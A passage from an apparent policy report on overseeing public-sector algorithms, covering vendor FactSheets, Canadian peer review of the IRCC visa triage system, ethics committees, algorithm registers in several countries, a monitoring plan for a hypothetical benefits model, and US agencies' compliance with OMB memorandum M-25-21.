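Amsterdam could run these tests because it had built the model itself. An agency that buys one often has to start from what the vendor is willing to reveal. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments ask vendors to answer. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public bodies, created the form, and more than 300 public-sector organisations use it.

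The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each answer from one to three on a published transparency scale. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not how good its product is.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 receiving full marks. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. One said only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test cases. For the benefits model, a buyer could not tell from such a figure whether 24% or 65% of flags were right.

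Several vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise, understandably, since the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. They also feared that public records laws would expose their methods to competitors. Some could not answer fully because they had built their products on other companies' models and did not know what data had gone into those models.

The sample is small. The FactSheets are also voluntary and mostly public, so a confidential or compulsory form might produce better answers. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor, and relying on independent audits, pilots and direct testing for the technical evaluation.

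### What an agency can demand by contract

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. To test the benefits model properly, it could ask the vendor to agree to the following terms:

- The vendor scores a set of the agency's past applications without seeing the outcomes, and returns a score for each one. The agency can then calculate precision and group error rates itself.
- The agency sets the threshold for a flag and can change it.
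- The vendor lists the model's inputs and describes where its training data came from, which years it covers and which people it includes.
- The vendor gives notice of any update, and the agency can repeat the tests before the update goes live.
- The agency may show the results to outside reviewers and publish the error rates.
- The agency can leave without penalty if the pilot meets one of the agreed conditions for stopping.

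Most of these terms do not require the vendor to reveal its code or methods, because the agency can calculate error rates from the scores and the known outcomes. A vendor that built its product on another company's model may be unable to describe all the training data, but it can still score the test applications.

Privacy law does not have to prevent outside testing. Amsterdam could not give journalists at Lighthouse Reports its applicants' records, so it ran their tests on its own systems and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A contract should therefore require the vendor to keep every version of the model that the agency tests, and the agency should keep the test files, so that someone else can repeat the work.

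## Independent review and consultation

In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop work on Smart Check, but the city went ahead with its pilot. Most outside reviewers of public algorithms have similarly little power. They can point out a flaw that the project team missed, but an official responsible for the programme decides whether to fix it.

| | Who picks the reviewers | What they see | Can they block a system? | How often officials follow the advice |
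|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert peer review in Canada | The department that wants the system | The questionnaire, supporting documents and, where possible, the model | No | No official count |
| West Midlands Police data ethics committee | The force and the elected police commissioner | Proposals and results presented by the force's analysts | No, the chief constable decides | No official count, but the minutes are public |
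| New South Wales AI Review Committee | The state government | The agency's own assessment | No, the agency decides | Unknown |
| Patient panel for England's National Health Service (2022 design) | The health service | The developer's draft assessment and a presentation | No, but a separate committee can refuse the developer data | No published cases |

### Peer review under Canada's directive

Canadian departments need a peer review for every system at Level II or above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first published in January 2025, explains how to arrange one. The department picks the reviewers, who may come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a private firm. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience, either technical or in a field such as ethics or privacy. They must disclose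 conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review. The Secretariat also warns departments against reviewing each other's systems.

The guide draws on a process designed by two University of Ottawa researchers, Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, they found no other government doing this kind of review, so they studied privacy assessments, environmental assessments and research ethics instead.

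Reviewers check the questionnaire against the department's evidence, which should include bias tests, data sources and the privacy assessment, but they do not have to reproduce the results. Their most important job is to check the impact level, because the other duties depend on it. GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist*, a form for reviewers, includes a question on whether any discrepancy points to a different level. If the hypothetical benefits agency had answered "no" to two questions about its vendor's data only because nobody knew the answers, a reviewer who got the facts from the vendor could restore the eight missing points and return the model to Level III.

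If the reviewer finds such a discrepancy, the review should pause until the department deals with it. This gives the reviewer some leverage, since the directive requires the department to publish the review or a summary before launch. But the reviewer cannot stop the launch. The project lead writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers both the response and the review. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, which the Secretariat encourages but does not require it to publish.

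*Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises a review of a work permit system at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). The system uses fixed criteria, with no AI, to approve the eligibility of routine applicants. A data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, carried out the review, relying on documents that IRCC supplied. The team had no significant concerns, but recommended that IRCC say more clearly who would monitor the system and explain how it would keep officers from being swayed by the system's approvals.

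IRCC acted on both points. It assigned responsibility for monitoring and arranged for staff to reassess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week. It also trained officers and left the system's rules out of their manual. Leaving out the rules only partly addresses the reviewers' concern that officers would be less strict if they knew the system had approved someone's eligibility, because officers can know about the approval without knowing the rules. The random sample is a better safeguard because it can reveal mistaken approvals.

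Other reviews are harder to find. In *Fair Process*, a law thesis on automated immigration decisions, Tao (2025) counted 26 published Canadian assessments by June 2025, 11 of them from IRCC. Very few had their peer reviews attached. IRCC's published reviews were mostly short summaries written by the department itself, although the Secretariat's guide reserves summaries for cases where security, privacy or intellectual property limits disclosure. The directive also provides no stage at which the public can comment on a draft assessment.

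### What the visa triage system automates

IRCC's best-documented system sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which many people need to visit Canada. Applicants must be eligible, which includes showing that they will leave at the end of their stay, and admissible, which involves security and criminal checks. The system can approve eligibility but not admissibility.

Tao reconstructed the process from internal documents. Rules written by officers first remove certain applications from automated processing. The model then sorts the rest into three tiers. Tier 1 is for routine applications and has a target approval rate of 99%. The system finds these applicants eligible without an officer's review. Officers assess the eligibility of everyone in Tiers 2 and 3. They also check every applicant's admissibility and make all final decisions.

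IRCC trained the model on past decisions. It uses decision trees, which split applications into smaller and smaller groups, one criterion at a time. For China, this produced five rules for Tier 1 and 159 for the other tiers. The system sends 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers for a full review as a check on its approvals. This can catch applicants who were approved too easily, but not applicants who belonged in Tier 1 and were placed in another tier.

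The department began using the system for applications from China and India in 2018. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the system made eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster. This figure covers only one step of processing, so an applicant's total wait may have fallen by much less. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

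### A Level II system with "little to no impact" on rights

IRCC rated the system Level II, or moderate impact, and answered "little to no impact" to the question about rights and freedoms. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of the visa system and its applicants, reports three reasons for this answer: the system only sorts applications, it automates only positive findings, and its rules follow immigration law.

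Those are good reasons to think that the software will not wrongly refuse anyone by itself. But they do not cover its effects on applicants it leaves out of Tier 1, who face an eligibility review that others skip and may wait longer for a decision. Officers are not told the triage result, but as Tao points out, they can infer that a file is in Tier 2 or 3 because they are asked to assess eligibility. If that makes them more suspicious, the system could affect refusals even though it does not recommend them.

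IRCC also considered the applicants not particularly vulnerable, since a mistake might disrupt their travel plans or make them miss a meeting. Tao objects that some people apply to visit family, and that others need a visa to reach Canada and claim refugee protection. IRCC's description may fit most business travellers and tourists, but a rating that covers every overseas applicant should also account for those whom a mistake would harm most.

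### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the system in 2018. According to Das and colleagues, its report called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised decision trees for being easy to interpret. The report also covered how IRCC split its data for training and testing, and how it compensated for having few refusals by training on fewer approvals.

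The Council endorsed retraining the model every three months and recommended monitoring the settings used for retraining. It also suggested trying more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks. IRCC replied that it had kept decision trees because the alternatives would be harder to explain. This was reasonable, since a modest gain in accuracy might not justify a model whose sorting nobody could explain to an applicant. Because an agency can have good reason to reject a recommendation, the number accepted would be a crude measure of a review's value.

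The review mostly covered modelling methods and included little about how officers make decisions. It also predates the directive, and the Government of Canada acknowledges on the system's official record that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. When the Council did the review in 2018, the system handled only Chinese and Indian applications. Tao reports that China, India and the rest of the world have different rules, so the review could not have tested the rules that applicants from most countries now face.

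IRCC did not release the peer review until January 2025. The Open Government Portal dates the system's assessment to 21 January 2022, three days before IRCC announced the worldwide extension, so for three years applicants worldwide could read IRCC's own ratings but not the outside review. The delay may not have broken the rules in force at the time of the extension. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later proposed making departments complete the review before deployment and publish at least a summary, and the directive now requires both.

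### What applicants wrote on Reddit

The visa study, published in July 2026, compared these official documents with applicants' own accounts. Das and colleagues first coded the assessment and the peer review using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms that covers bureaucratic processes, human discretion and the algorithm itself. They found little detail about which features the model used or how its sorting affected the outcome. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

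In September 2025, researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped posts with similar meanings into 42 clusters, and two of the researchers checked the clusters by hand. Three clusters were specifically about visitor visas, one each on refusals, waiting times, and when and how to apply. The researchers read these closely and labelled recurring concerns, such as guessing how much money an applicant needs. They describe three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience.

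**Epistemic asymmetry** is unequal access to the reasons for a decision. Officials can inspect the decision trees and audit records, while applicants try to work out the criteria from each other's refusals. The study takes its title from a post about a traveller who declared C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada and was refused partly because of his finances. Other users typically advised applicants to show that they owned property or had a job to return to.

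**Jurisdictional asymmetry** means that people subject to the same system are in unequal positions, depending on their nationality and where they apply. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply with his family or alone. Another user wondered whether a US visa would speed up the process. The official assessment covers bias testing by gender but includes little on nationality or wealth.

**Temporal-relational asymmetry** concerns how waiting affects people's lives and families. Users compared waits of 270 days with official estimates that had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would harm their future chances. IRCC had rated the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but a visa issued after the birth would come too late for her parents to be there.

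Some of the applicants' guesses were partly right. IRCC does use separate rules for some countries. In its 2022 briefing, IRCC also cited applications from certain clients whom Canada had approved to visit in the past ten years as an example of routine applications. This information was public, but applicants would be unlikely to look for it in a briefing for parliamentarians.

The study is better evidence of what the official documents omit than of what the triage system does. The three visitor visa clusters made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and someone with a refusal or a long delay has more reason to post than someone whose visa arrived quickly. The sample also lacked deleted posts. The researchers treat the posts as individual accounts, not representative public opinion.

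The posts also cannot show that triage caused the problems. Applicants did not know how the system had sorted their files, and the researchers did not compare waits or refusals before and after IRCC introduced it. A long wait could come from staff shortages, security checks or a surge in applications. Triage might even shorten waits for complicated cases by freeing officers from routine ones. Testing the effect of triage would require IRCC's figures by tier and nationality.

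The department defended its system in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a news report on the study, saying that officers assess applications fairly regardless of country of origin, that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration, and that its tools do not make or alter decisions. The last claim is hard to reconcile with IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, which lists the visa system under "Automated decision making" because it automatically approves eligibility. The claim is accurate only if "decision" means the final approval or refusal.

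Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the triage system sorted them. Their records contain no simple note of whether the system was involved. The outlet also found that no independent review had examined whether the system produces uneven outcomes.

### Standing ethics committees

A standing committee can follow a system from proposal to use, while a peer reviewer usually looks at it once. West Midlands Police (the force that covers Birmingham) and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its members are independent of the force and include people with legal, technical and community experience. They question the force's data analysts about proposed projects and can recommend approval, changes or rejection.

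The committee's best-known case concerned a model meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. Wired reported in August 2020 that the model's developers had claimed a precision of up to 75% before they found a coding error. The true figure for the West Midlands was 14–19%. The committee unanimously rejected a proposal to continue developing the model in its existing form, and work on that version stopped.

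Officials clearly followed the committee's advice here, but by then the developers had found the error themselves and had little reason to continue. Committee members who see only slides and summary figures are unlikely to discover a mistake in the code, though they can ask what the police would do to someone the model wrongly identified as a future attacker. The committee's minutes are public, so outsiders can see which questions it asked. The British government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, which would remove one of the two offices the committee was set up to advise.

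New South Wales took a more centralised approach. From March 2022 the state required its agencies to assess their AI projects under a common framework. Agencies sent some large or risky projects to an AI Review Committee of experts from inside and outside government. The committee could compare projects across agencies, which a police force's own committee cannot do. But it only gave advice, and each agency remained responsible for its system. Unlike the West Midlands committee, it has no public series of minutes, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies changed a project because of its advice. In 2025 the state created an Office for AI to guide agencies.

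### Consulting the people affected

Canada's peer review guide recommends including affected groups "where possible", but does not require it. For the visa system, IRCC reported consulting academics, the federal privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. Immigration lawyers know a lot about refusals, but they mostly meet applicants who can afford a lawyer. Before IRCC rated the system's effects as reversible, a panel of past applicants could have told it about missed weddings and births.

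The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a more demanding process for the National Health Service in 2022. It applied to companies and researchers who wanted access to a planned national collection of medical images to build AI products. The developer would write down the possible harms of its product. It would then present the project at a workshop with about 8 to 12 people, chosen from a standing panel of patients and members of the public, and revise its assessment to reflect their concerns. A data access committee would read the revised assessment before deciding whether to release the images.

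Patients' comments would go to a body that could reject the project, though patients could not reject it themselves. The developer would also have to respond to them while it still needed the data. A benefits agency could copy this arrangement if its model relied on another body's records. For example, the tax authority could refuse to share income data until a panel of claimants had questioned the agency and the agency had answered in writing.

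The health service announced plans for a trial in February 2022 but does not appear to have published any assessment completed this way. It is therefore unclear whether patients' advice changes products or how much the workshops cost. The institute published its template and a user guide, so other organisations can try the method.

Consultation is also less useful once the agency has made the important choices. If the benefits agency consults claimants before signing a contract, they can ask why it needs to score families at all, whereas if it shows them a finished model, they can comment on the wording of letters or the complaints process.

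### Independence, access and expertise

The reviewers who know most about a system are often close to the department that wants it. Federal bodies reviewed all three of the IRCC systems whose reviewers are named in this report or in public records. The reviewers were the National Research Council, Global Affairs Canada and, for a system that handles requests to extend a visit, Shared Services Canada, according to the Government of Canada. Such reviewers can get security clearance and read confidential files more easily than outsiders. But they share an employer with the project team, and may one day need a reviewer for their own systems. Favourable reviews do not prove bias, since the systems may have been well designed.

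Reddit users had no ties to IRCC, but they had no access to the model and could only guess at its rules. The West Midlands committee was more independent than the federal reviewers and had more access than the Reddit users, but it still depended on the analysts for its figures.

Someone outside the department running the project could choose the reviewer, while the department still had to open its files. Canada's rules come close to allowing this, because a department may ask an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to conduct the review. Making review by the board the default for Level III and IV systems would reduce the department's influence without reducing the reviewer's access. It would cost more, and the board would need enough members to avoid long delays.

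Reviewers should also have expertise beyond modelling. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Dawn Hall, one of the officials who ran the Canadian questionnaire, credited a wider mix of staff with improving IRCC's assessments. A statistician with the benefits agency's test files could find that the model wrongly flags lone parents more often than other applicants, and lone parents could explain how a late payment affects their ability to pay rent. The agency should therefore give the claimants' panel the statistician's results before asking for its advice.

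## Publishing assessments and keeping them current

The department gives outside reviewers a system's file, but everyone else has to rely on what the department publishes, which may no longer describe the system in use.

### What departments must publish

Before a Canadian department puts a system into use, it must post the final results of its questionnaire in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for data and records. For systems at Level II or above, it must also publish the peer review or a summary of it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires the department to publish information after launch on how well the system meets the programme's objectives.

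Only the final version of the questionnaire has to be public. If the hypothetical benefits model scored Level III at the design stage and Level II just before launch, a reader of the portal would see only Level II and would not know that the score had changed.

Departments were slow to publish assessments at first. Research Money's early article on the questionnaire, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a Globe and Mail story reporting that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. Canada amended the directive in 2023 partly to ensure that departments published assessments before launching their systems, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

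US agencies have to publish only an inventory of uses. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems, but *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public cannot see. In Canada, by contrast, nearly half of the assessments published by August 2024 came from the immigration department.

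### What they may withhold

Under the 2024 version of the directive, departments made information public "where appropriate". The Government of Canada's draft of the 2025 amendments replaced this with the more specific "while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property". Privacy officials check each assessment before it goes on the portal. National security systems are outside the directive, but the Government of Canada advises departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. It notes that departments can sometimes publish assessments of these systems too, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid releasing sensitive information.

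The 2024 version also required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, unless the code processed highly classified data or access-to-information law would protect it. The draft amendments dropped that requirement but kept the government's right to test vendors' software and to let outside parties audit it. Ordinary readers have no such right and must rely on the department's answers.

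A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a central board, the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, for an exception. It has to explain why it cannot comply, but the guide mentions no duty to publish the request or the board's answer. So when an assessment is missing from the portal, a reader cannot tell whether the system is exempt or unfinished, the department has an exception, or the department has broken the rules.

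The benefits agency could reasonably keep secret the exact score that triggers a flag, since applicants could adjust their answers to stay below it. It has no comparable reason to hide how often the model wrongly flags lone parents, because that figure would not help anyone commit fraud.

### What should trigger a new assessment

Canadian departments must update a published assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada sets no fixed interval, but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle large volumes, affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or are rated Level III or IV.

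Using a system for a related service or lending it to another department counts as a significant change. Security patches and a move to cloud hosting do not. Retraining a model on newer data requires a new assessment only if it significantly affects what the system can do or how it works. A department can find this out only by testing the retrained model.

Suppose the benefits agency chose the simpler version of its model, which compares declared income with tax records. Investigators open 800 flagged applications a year and 200 chosen at random. If the agency retrains the model on those 1,000 files, four-fifths of the new data will come from applications the model had already flagged. The random files partly correct for this, but the agency should still repeat its error-rate tests for each group before using the retrained model.

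New data can also cause errors even if the model stays the same. If the tax authority changed its definition of income, honest applicants would appear to have declared the wrong amount, and the software would wrongly flag more of them. A rule that applies only to changes in function or scope could miss this, so the agency also has to monitor results.

Under the draft amendments, departments would record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the system, and use those records to find and correct problems. But the amendments set no thresholds for what counts as a problem, so a department could record a steady rise in complaints for a year before deciding that it had one.

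### A monitoring plan for the benefits model

In testing, 220 of the simpler model's 800 flags were correct, or 55 in every 200. The plan below is based on that rate and on the agency's promise to finish investigations within six weeks.

| Measure | Expected | Early warning | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags among 200, each quarter | 55 | Fewer than 45: analysts find the cause within 30 days | Fewer than 40: the agency stops using the flags |
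| Wrongful-flag rate for recent immigrants, and for lone parents, compared with other applicants | Equal | More than 1.5 times as high in one quarter: analysts find the cause within 30 days | More than 1.5 times as high over a year: the agency stops using the flags |
| Irregular applications among the 200 random files, each year | 10 | 15 or more: analysts check whether the model is missing a new pattern | 20 or more: the agency repeats its pre-launch tests |
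| Investigations that last over six weeks, each month | None | 5%: managers add staff | 10%: investigators open no new flagged files until they clear the backlog |
| Upheld complaints with the same cause | None | One: staff look for the same error in other files | Three in a quarter: the agency corrects every affected file and updates the assessment |

The early warnings allow for chance. A model working exactly as it did in testing would still produce fewer than 45 correct flags about once every 20 quarters. Stopping the model each time would be wasteful, but an inquiry takes little effort. The model would produce fewer than 40 correct flags by chance less than once every 100 quarters.

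Smaller groups need to be measured over a longer period. Recent immigrants are a tenth of applicants, so with equal treatment about 14 or 15 of them would be wrongly flagged in a quarter. Six or seven more would be enough to cross the 1.5 threshold, and that too would happen by chance in roughly one quarter out of 20. Over a full year, such a gap would almost never arise by chance. But waiting that long could let a real bias last for months, so the quarterly warning has a deadline.

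Complaints can reveal errors, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that there are none, because an applicant who does not know why a payment is under review has little basis for complaining. Under the plan, one upheld complaint is therefore reason to search for other errors, and a lack of complaints never counts as a good result.

If the agency stops using the flags, investigators can choose files at random until a named official approves an updated assessment. The agency should publish the quarterly figures next to that assessment, including those for quarters with no problems.

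### Why 22 assessments and 409 systems do not make a compliance rate

Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum, and Tao counted 26 by June 2025. More have followed, including one that the immigration department released in August 2025 on the facial recognition it uses for passports. The Open Government Portal tags that assessment with both "Peer Review" and "GBA Plus".

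In November 2025 the government released its first AI register, which has 409 entries. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports over 400 systems from 42 institutions. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, but this is not the share of their AI that departments have assessed, because both the numerator and the denominator are wrong for that calculation.

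Many of the 409 systems on the register need no published assessment. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found that 44% were in development and 39% in production. Because the final assessment is due only before launch, the duty to publish could have applied to roughly 160 systems then in use, plus any retired ones it had covered earlier. Some of those 160 help lawyers search case law or scientists spot oil spills, and so make no administrative decision about anyone. Others predate April 2020 or belong to bodies outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which has a fraud-detection system on the register.

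Some assessments cover systems that an AI register would not list, such as the work permit system, which uses no AI. The two counts are also 15 months apart.

The study also reports that about 86% of the registered systems are for government employees to use. This figure could mislead in the opposite direction, by understating how much the systems affect the public. Employees use the visa triage tool and the benefits model, for example, and both affect members of the public. So does the border agency's SSAName3, which helps staff flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register.

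Das and colleagues also cite a finding, from a register kept at Western University in Ontario, that only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. This figure fairly measures how little the public can read, but it would measure noncompliance only if all 303 tools had been subject to a duty to publish.

Calculating a true compliance rate requires a list of the systems that the directive covers. The Secretariat could produce one by adding a question to the register about whether the directive applies to each system and, if not, why not.

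### What the Canadian register leaves out

Das and colleagues found that the 409 entries gave the most detail on technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains. The entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some acknowledged uncertainty by openly describing a tool as a pilot, others stressed its accuracy and reliability, and many did not mention that it could be wrong. For SSAName3, the researchers found almost nothing on whether officers must act on a flag or may ignore it.

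About a quarter of the entries (24.4%) did not specify their data. Outside vendors had built 38.1% of the systems, including 46 built by Microsoft, so departments may not have known much more about many systems than they wrote in the entries.

The researchers argue that these gaps affect what the public can hold the government to account for, because they make AI look like a reliable tool rather than part of a decision that someone could contest. The clear pattern in the entries is partly explained by how the government compiled them. The Government of Canada calls this version a "minimum viable product", assembled from existing material such as impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Nobody had asked departments to describe training or discretion for this purpose. The study is therefore better evidence of what the government should ask departments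 for the next version than of what departments have failed to do.

The government consulted the public on that next version until 31 March 2026. In her comments, *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa asked for links to impact and privacy assessments, a note of where humans are involved in the process, and performance data such as whether a system had reduced a backlog or generated complaints. She accepted that some cybersecurity and national security tools should stay off the register, but was warier of a general exemption for the police. The Dutch register has 13 policing entries, including ones for facial recognition and predictive policing.

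### German, Dutch and British registers

Germany has no comprehensive federal register. Peljto and colleagues audited the two main platforms that come closest to one, using a checklist drawn from a 2025 proposal for a national register. They marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, missing or impossible to check from outside.

The more relevant platform is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), which covers public administration. It listed 46 systems in use when it opened in January 2025 and 115 by May 2026. Peljto and colleagues found that the fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation, and that the fields for fundamental rights were filled in only occasionally. The other platform, which mainly promotes research and industry, has no such fields.

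An agency may have completed its DPIA even if the field is empty, since data protection law requires the assessment but not its publication. Still, the empty fields show that adding a field achieves little when entry is voluntary and agencies can leave it blank without giving a reason. The audit's criticism is also somewhat harsh for platforms built largely to help agencies reuse each other's software, though the Marktplatz describes itself as a transparency register.

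The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since December 2022. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that, at the time, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight bodies and campaigners told her that the entries were of limited use to them. Registration did help inside agencies, because civil servants had to think about a system's legal basis and risks to fill in the form.

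Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing algorithmic tools, in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. As with Canada's 22 assessments, the number of published records would not show how many tools should have had a record.

### What outsiders can do with the records

Published assessments have been most useful to people who already knew what to look for. For Canadian immigration lawyers, they are the main public source on the immigration department's automated systems. When the department published a Gender-based Analysis Plus alongside its assessment of a tool for the youth work programme, Tao called the disclosure "unheard of". According to the World Privacy Forum, the disclosure helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department sorted applicants.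 Lawyers who know this can prepare applications differently and ask better questions after a refusal.

The published assessments and the AI register are much less useful together than they should be, because the register has no field for a link. For example, the employment insurance model that scored 30 points has a detailed published assessment. The same model appears to be on the register as "Employment Insurance ML Workload", described as finding cases where a recalculation would change nothing. A reader who started there would have to guess that an assessment existed and search for it under another title.

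Outsiders also struggle to see what has changed. The Open Government Portal gives the date each record was last modified, but this does not show whether anyone reassessed the system. Four assessments from three departments have modification dates between 20 and 22 November 2024, which suggests routine administrative updates rather than four separate reviews. One of them is for the tool that checked travellers' proof of vaccination, which Canada had stopped requiring in October 2022. The visa triage record was modified in January 2025, the same month the department finally released the peer review.

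Published records also leave out reasons. The spreadsheet tool Chinook is not on the register under that name. This may be because the immigration department maintains that it contains no AI, but the register does not list excluded systems or explain why they were excluded. In the United States, researchers had to match thousands of inventory entries by title before they could even ask why a rating had fallen.

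Most of this would take little work to fix. A permanent identifier could link each register entry to its assessment, peer review and monitoring results, and agencies could be required to explain any blank field. The German proposal also calls for a full history of every entry, showing when each fact was true and when the agency recorded it. If the benefits agency lowered its flagging threshold in March but didn't update the register until June, a family flagged in April could see which threshold had applied to them and that the public record was wrong at the time.

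## Enforcement inside government

Someone who finds an empty field in a public register can complain, but cannot order the agency to fill it in or to stop using the system. The people best placed to give that order work for the same government, either as the agency's leaders or in the central offices that set its rules and review its budget.

### How a government controls its own agencies

The simplest control is to require a named official to accept the remaining risk in writing before the hypothetical benefits agency uses its model. If honest applicants later wait months for their money, ministers and auditors know whom to ask. The requirement achieves little, however, if the official is too junior to refuse, or if superiors judge that official mainly on whether projects launch on time.

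For riskier systems, a government can require approval from outside the agency. A central office has no stake in the project and can compare it with others. But it sees only what the agency sends, and it can delay harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

A government can also enforce assessments through its spending. A budget office can refuse to fund a system that has no assessment, and a purchasing office can write conditions into contracts. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, issued a standard clause for AI contracts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the clause beforehand were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. A contract mainly binds the vendor, so it can give the benefits agency the right to test the model but cannot make the agency use that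 right.

Normally an agency can keep using a system until someone shows that it does harm. Under a stop order with a deadline, the agency must show by that date that its safeguards are in place, or else switch the system off. The main US policy works this way.

### The seven practices in the US memorandum

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025 gave agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Many of the requirements have qualifications that leave the agency some choice.

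| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for realistic results and plan how to reduce risks | Without access to the code or data, it can test the vendor's outputs instead |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it periodically | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
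| Training | Train operators periodically on the particular system | The agency sets the interval |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe | A fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate", and an existing appeals process may be enough |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

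If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". At the benefits agency, investigators would go back to choosing files themselves while payments continued. OMB sets no deadline for stopping and no penalty for an agency that does not stop, but it can ask for an agency's documentation at any time or examine it in a periodic review. Agencies must also publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036.

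Under the Biden administration's rules, agencies could ask OMB for extensions. The Department of Homeland Security obtained five short ones, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. The 2025 memorandum does not provide for extensions, but it allows pilots and waivers.

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable", and people must be able to opt in and out where possible.

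A waiver exempts one system from one or more requirements. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver or state that it has none. Agencies can set stricter conditions, and the National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

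The waiver conditions are sensible, but one of the agency's own officials decides whether they are met, and OMB receives the report only after the waiver has taken effect. The benefits agency could not get a waiver just because testing was expensive, but it could if that official accepted the argument that the expense threatened a critical operation.

### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply with AI risk management requirements, then compared the answers with the agencies' inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

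| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Reported pausing or stopping every use that fell short | It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text |
| NASA | Reported removing uses that fell short, and kept one high-impact use | Monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment | Nothing that FedScoop identified |
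| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Its other two high-impact uses had no information about appeals |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and reported no terminations | The inventory had no risk ratings |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
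| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | It did not answer FedScoop's questions |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory | Readers could not tell whether high-impact uses complied |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, so they had nothing to fix.

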